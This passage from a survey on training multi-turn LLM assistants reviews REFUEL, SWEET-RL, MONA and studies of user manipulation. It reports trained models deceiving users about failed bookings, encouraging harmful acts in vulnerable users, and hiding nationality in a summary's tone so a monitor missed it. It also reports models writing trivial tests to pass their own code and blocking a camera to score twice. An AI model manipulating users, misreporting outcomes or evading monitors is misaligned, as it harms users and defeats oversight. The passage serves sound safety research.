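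Extending the horizon raised the average by two or three points with either source of earlier turns, and using the current model's own conversations helped about as much. Each figure comes from 500 conversations and has a standard error of about two points, so several of the differences between individual figures could be chance. REFUEL beat the much larger Llama 3.1 at turns four and five, but Llama was ahead on average, at 61.2 per cent.

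A second experiment took the user's messages from existing datasets, so the model couldn't influence them and gained nothing by asking clarifying questions. REFUEL still scored 79.6 per cent, against 73.4 for training only on the last reply in the model's own conversations. Some of its advantage must therefore come from something other than getting information from the user. On the same dataset, training on any turn of stored conversations reached only 34.4 per cent, so a longer horizon can do harm when the histories come from another model.

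### A critic that knows what the user wants

REFUEL has to continue every conversation twice, which is practical only with a simulated user. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses stored conversations instead. During training, its critic also receives information that the model will not have once deployed, such as the finished program the user has in mind. In the bed example, the critic would be given the customer's preference for a black double bed, while the assistant would still have to ask.

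The critic is itself a language model. Its advantage for a reply a with L tokens, given the conversation s and the hidden information c, is

A(s, a, c) = (1/L) × Σᵢ log[ π_θ(aᵢ | s, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁, c) / π_ref(aᵢ | s, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁, c) ]

where π_θ is the critic and π_ref its frozen starting point. Training uses pairs of conversations about the same task and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the sum of the advantages over all turns in each. The task's reward decides which conversation counts as better, so no person judges them. The actor then writes 16 candidate replies at each turn, the critic ranks them, and DPO trains the actor to prefer a reply from the top half to one from the bottom half. The first comparison is thus between conversations and the second between replies, with one advantage per turn connecting them, and the update covers every token of both replies.

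Comparing conversations determines only the sum of the turn advantages, just as comparing replies determines only the sum of the token rewards. The critic can identify which turn helped only by generalizing across tasks, and the hidden information makes this easier.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues tested this on collaborative programming. A simulated user describes a function vaguely, answers questions about it for up to ten rounds, and never writes code. The task counts as a success if the final function passes ten hidden tests. Without further training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 succeeded in 6.9 per cent of tasks when it had to answer at once and in 22.4 per cent when it could ask questions. The table shows how training changed the results.

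| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitation of successful conversations | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole conversations, no critic | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic with a separate numerical output | 36.2% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the hidden information | 31.2% |

DPO on whole conversations reinforces the questions that led to a good result, but it also reinforces every other reply in the conversation. SWEET-RL assigns credit more selectively, which added six points and brought the small model level with GPT-4o. Without the hidden information, the turn-level critic did worse than no critic. The method also needed enough data, and with 3,000 stored conversations it still trailed DPO on whole conversations. When the researchers did not divide the advantage by the reply's length, the actor wrote shorter and shorter replies, and success fell to 3.6 per cent.

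A shop rarely has such hidden information. It might know afterwards which bed a customer bought and kept, but not which bed would have suited a customer who left.

### Credit for changing the user

When value runs across turns, a reply can have a higher action value because it finds out what the user wants or because it changes what the user wants or believes, and the action value alone doesn't show which. If the reward is the customer's rating, "Which size?" may get credit because it leads to a suitable bed, and "Everyone your age buys a single" may get credit because it persuades the customer to be happy with whatever the shop has in stock.

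Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a safety-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

| Conversation | Length in turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | To encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement |
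| Political questions | 1 | To agree strongly with the user, even on extreme views |
| Booking a ticket | 2 | To say that a failed booking had worked, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |

In the last environment, simulated users who took the risky action enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model received more reward a turn after pushing them towards it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. The two one-turn environments show that a model can also learn to exploit users without any value from later turns, if the users supply the reward.

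Even when only 2 per cent of the therapy users were vulnerable and gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from clues in their background, while treating the others properly. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed. Adding safety examples to the training data improved those scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

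None of this measures the effect of a longer horizon. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and harm was not clearly greater than with one or two steps. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. This is plausible because an action receives credit for more of the user's later replies when the horizon is longer, but their experiments neither confirm nor refute it.

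Shortening the horizon also has a drawback for users. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that preferences about the next turn reinforce agreement and validation, even when a user would be better off with disagreement. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of later user behaviour, each over a known period, instead of a single positive reaction. A developer can then give a negative weight to behaviour that suggests the model is gaming the reward. A shop, for example, could reward purchases and penalize returns, though this method works only for harms that are measured.

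Models can also learn to game the reward by asking questions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model over several turns with simulated users. The reward model's scores kept rising, while results on a separate evaluation, MindEval, improved at first and then fell. The model had learned to ask several questions at once and to frame them as a choice of options, as it also did in single-turn training. Penalties for such patterns kept the MindEval results high. A longer horizon can thus teach a model to ask questions, but if the final score favours the appearance of asking, the model may learn only to imitate it.

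Goals given in a model's instructions can also change how it influences users without any training, so an audit that covers only the training reward would miss this effect. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation in long conversations, varied the instructions given to DeepSeek-V3.2. Instructions to comply with rules tended to reduce the most harmful kinds of manipulation, while instructions to reach a goal could shift the model towards more covert emotional pressure.

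### Approval that ignores the outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting the link between turns and relying on a judge who looks ahead. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

r(s, a) + γV(s′)

whereas MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, favours the one with the highest

r(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action led to. An overseer who thinks knowing the size will help can reward "Which size?" as soon as the assistant writes it. The assistant gets no further credit if the customer then becomes easier to please, so training gives it no incentive to influence the customer for the sake of later rewards.

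The aim is to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward through several actions that work only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three environments. In each comparison, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in their horizon.

In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on proper tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better, because the second step's reward no longer influenced how the model wrote the tests.

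In the second, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training led the model to hide the nationality in the summary's tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. Swapping the nationalities sharply reduced this model's accuracy but did not affect that of the model trained with MONA.

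The third, Camera Dropbox, is a simple grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects this, so an agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. The fully short-sighted agent did not learn to block the camera. Blocking became more likely as the horizon grew, although an agent with poor approval needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all.

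None of these environments involves a conversation with a user, so MONA's effect on manipulation has only been inferred. MONA should remove the delayed credit in Williams and colleagues' risky-advice environment if someone other than the user gives the approval. It would not help in their therapy environment, where users reward the harmful reply immediately. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot prevent single-step hacks such as sycophancy.

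The action unit matters here for a different reason than in credit assignment. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a step should be the largest unit the overseer can evaluate accurately, and they give a turn of dialogue as a natural choice. If a step were an entire conversation, the model could carry out a whole plan inside it, and MONA would offer no protection.

The drawback of MONA is that the model learns only plans whose steps look good to the overseer, so an overseer who prefers lists of beds will get them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake and which MONA would probably not have taught. They thought better monitoring would be enough for the systems of early 2025, and recommended MONA for later ones whose plans people might be unable to check.

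MONA's rule against looking at outcomes conflicts with the case for MTPO. Shani and colleagues want raters to see how the user responds because a clarifying question is hard to judge without the response. When Farquhar and colleagues tested a version that based approval on continuing the loan task with a frozen copy of the model, the hidden signals returned. REFUEL also scores a reply by playing out what follows, so it would give up most of the protection that MONA is meant to provide. The disagreement matters little for a question like "Which size?", which an experienced salesperson could probably judge without seeing the answer. It matters more when nobody can predict which question will help.

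Farquhar and colleagues also discuss two contrary positions. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing raters a simulated outcome to reduce sycophancy. This addresses the single-step problem that MONA leaves open but brings back the multi-step one. Ngo argued in 2020 that a model trained short-sightedly may still learn to pursue longer plans of its own. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the incentive from training and cannot guarantee how the model behaves.

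*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the published contrast between MONA and ordinary PPO on the grid task, and added a version where approval comes from a learned model instead of a formula supplied by the researchers. This is closer to how a developer would have to use MONA in conversation, where a reward model would provide the overseer's approval. If that model learns from how past conversations turned out, it can bring those outcomes back into the reward.
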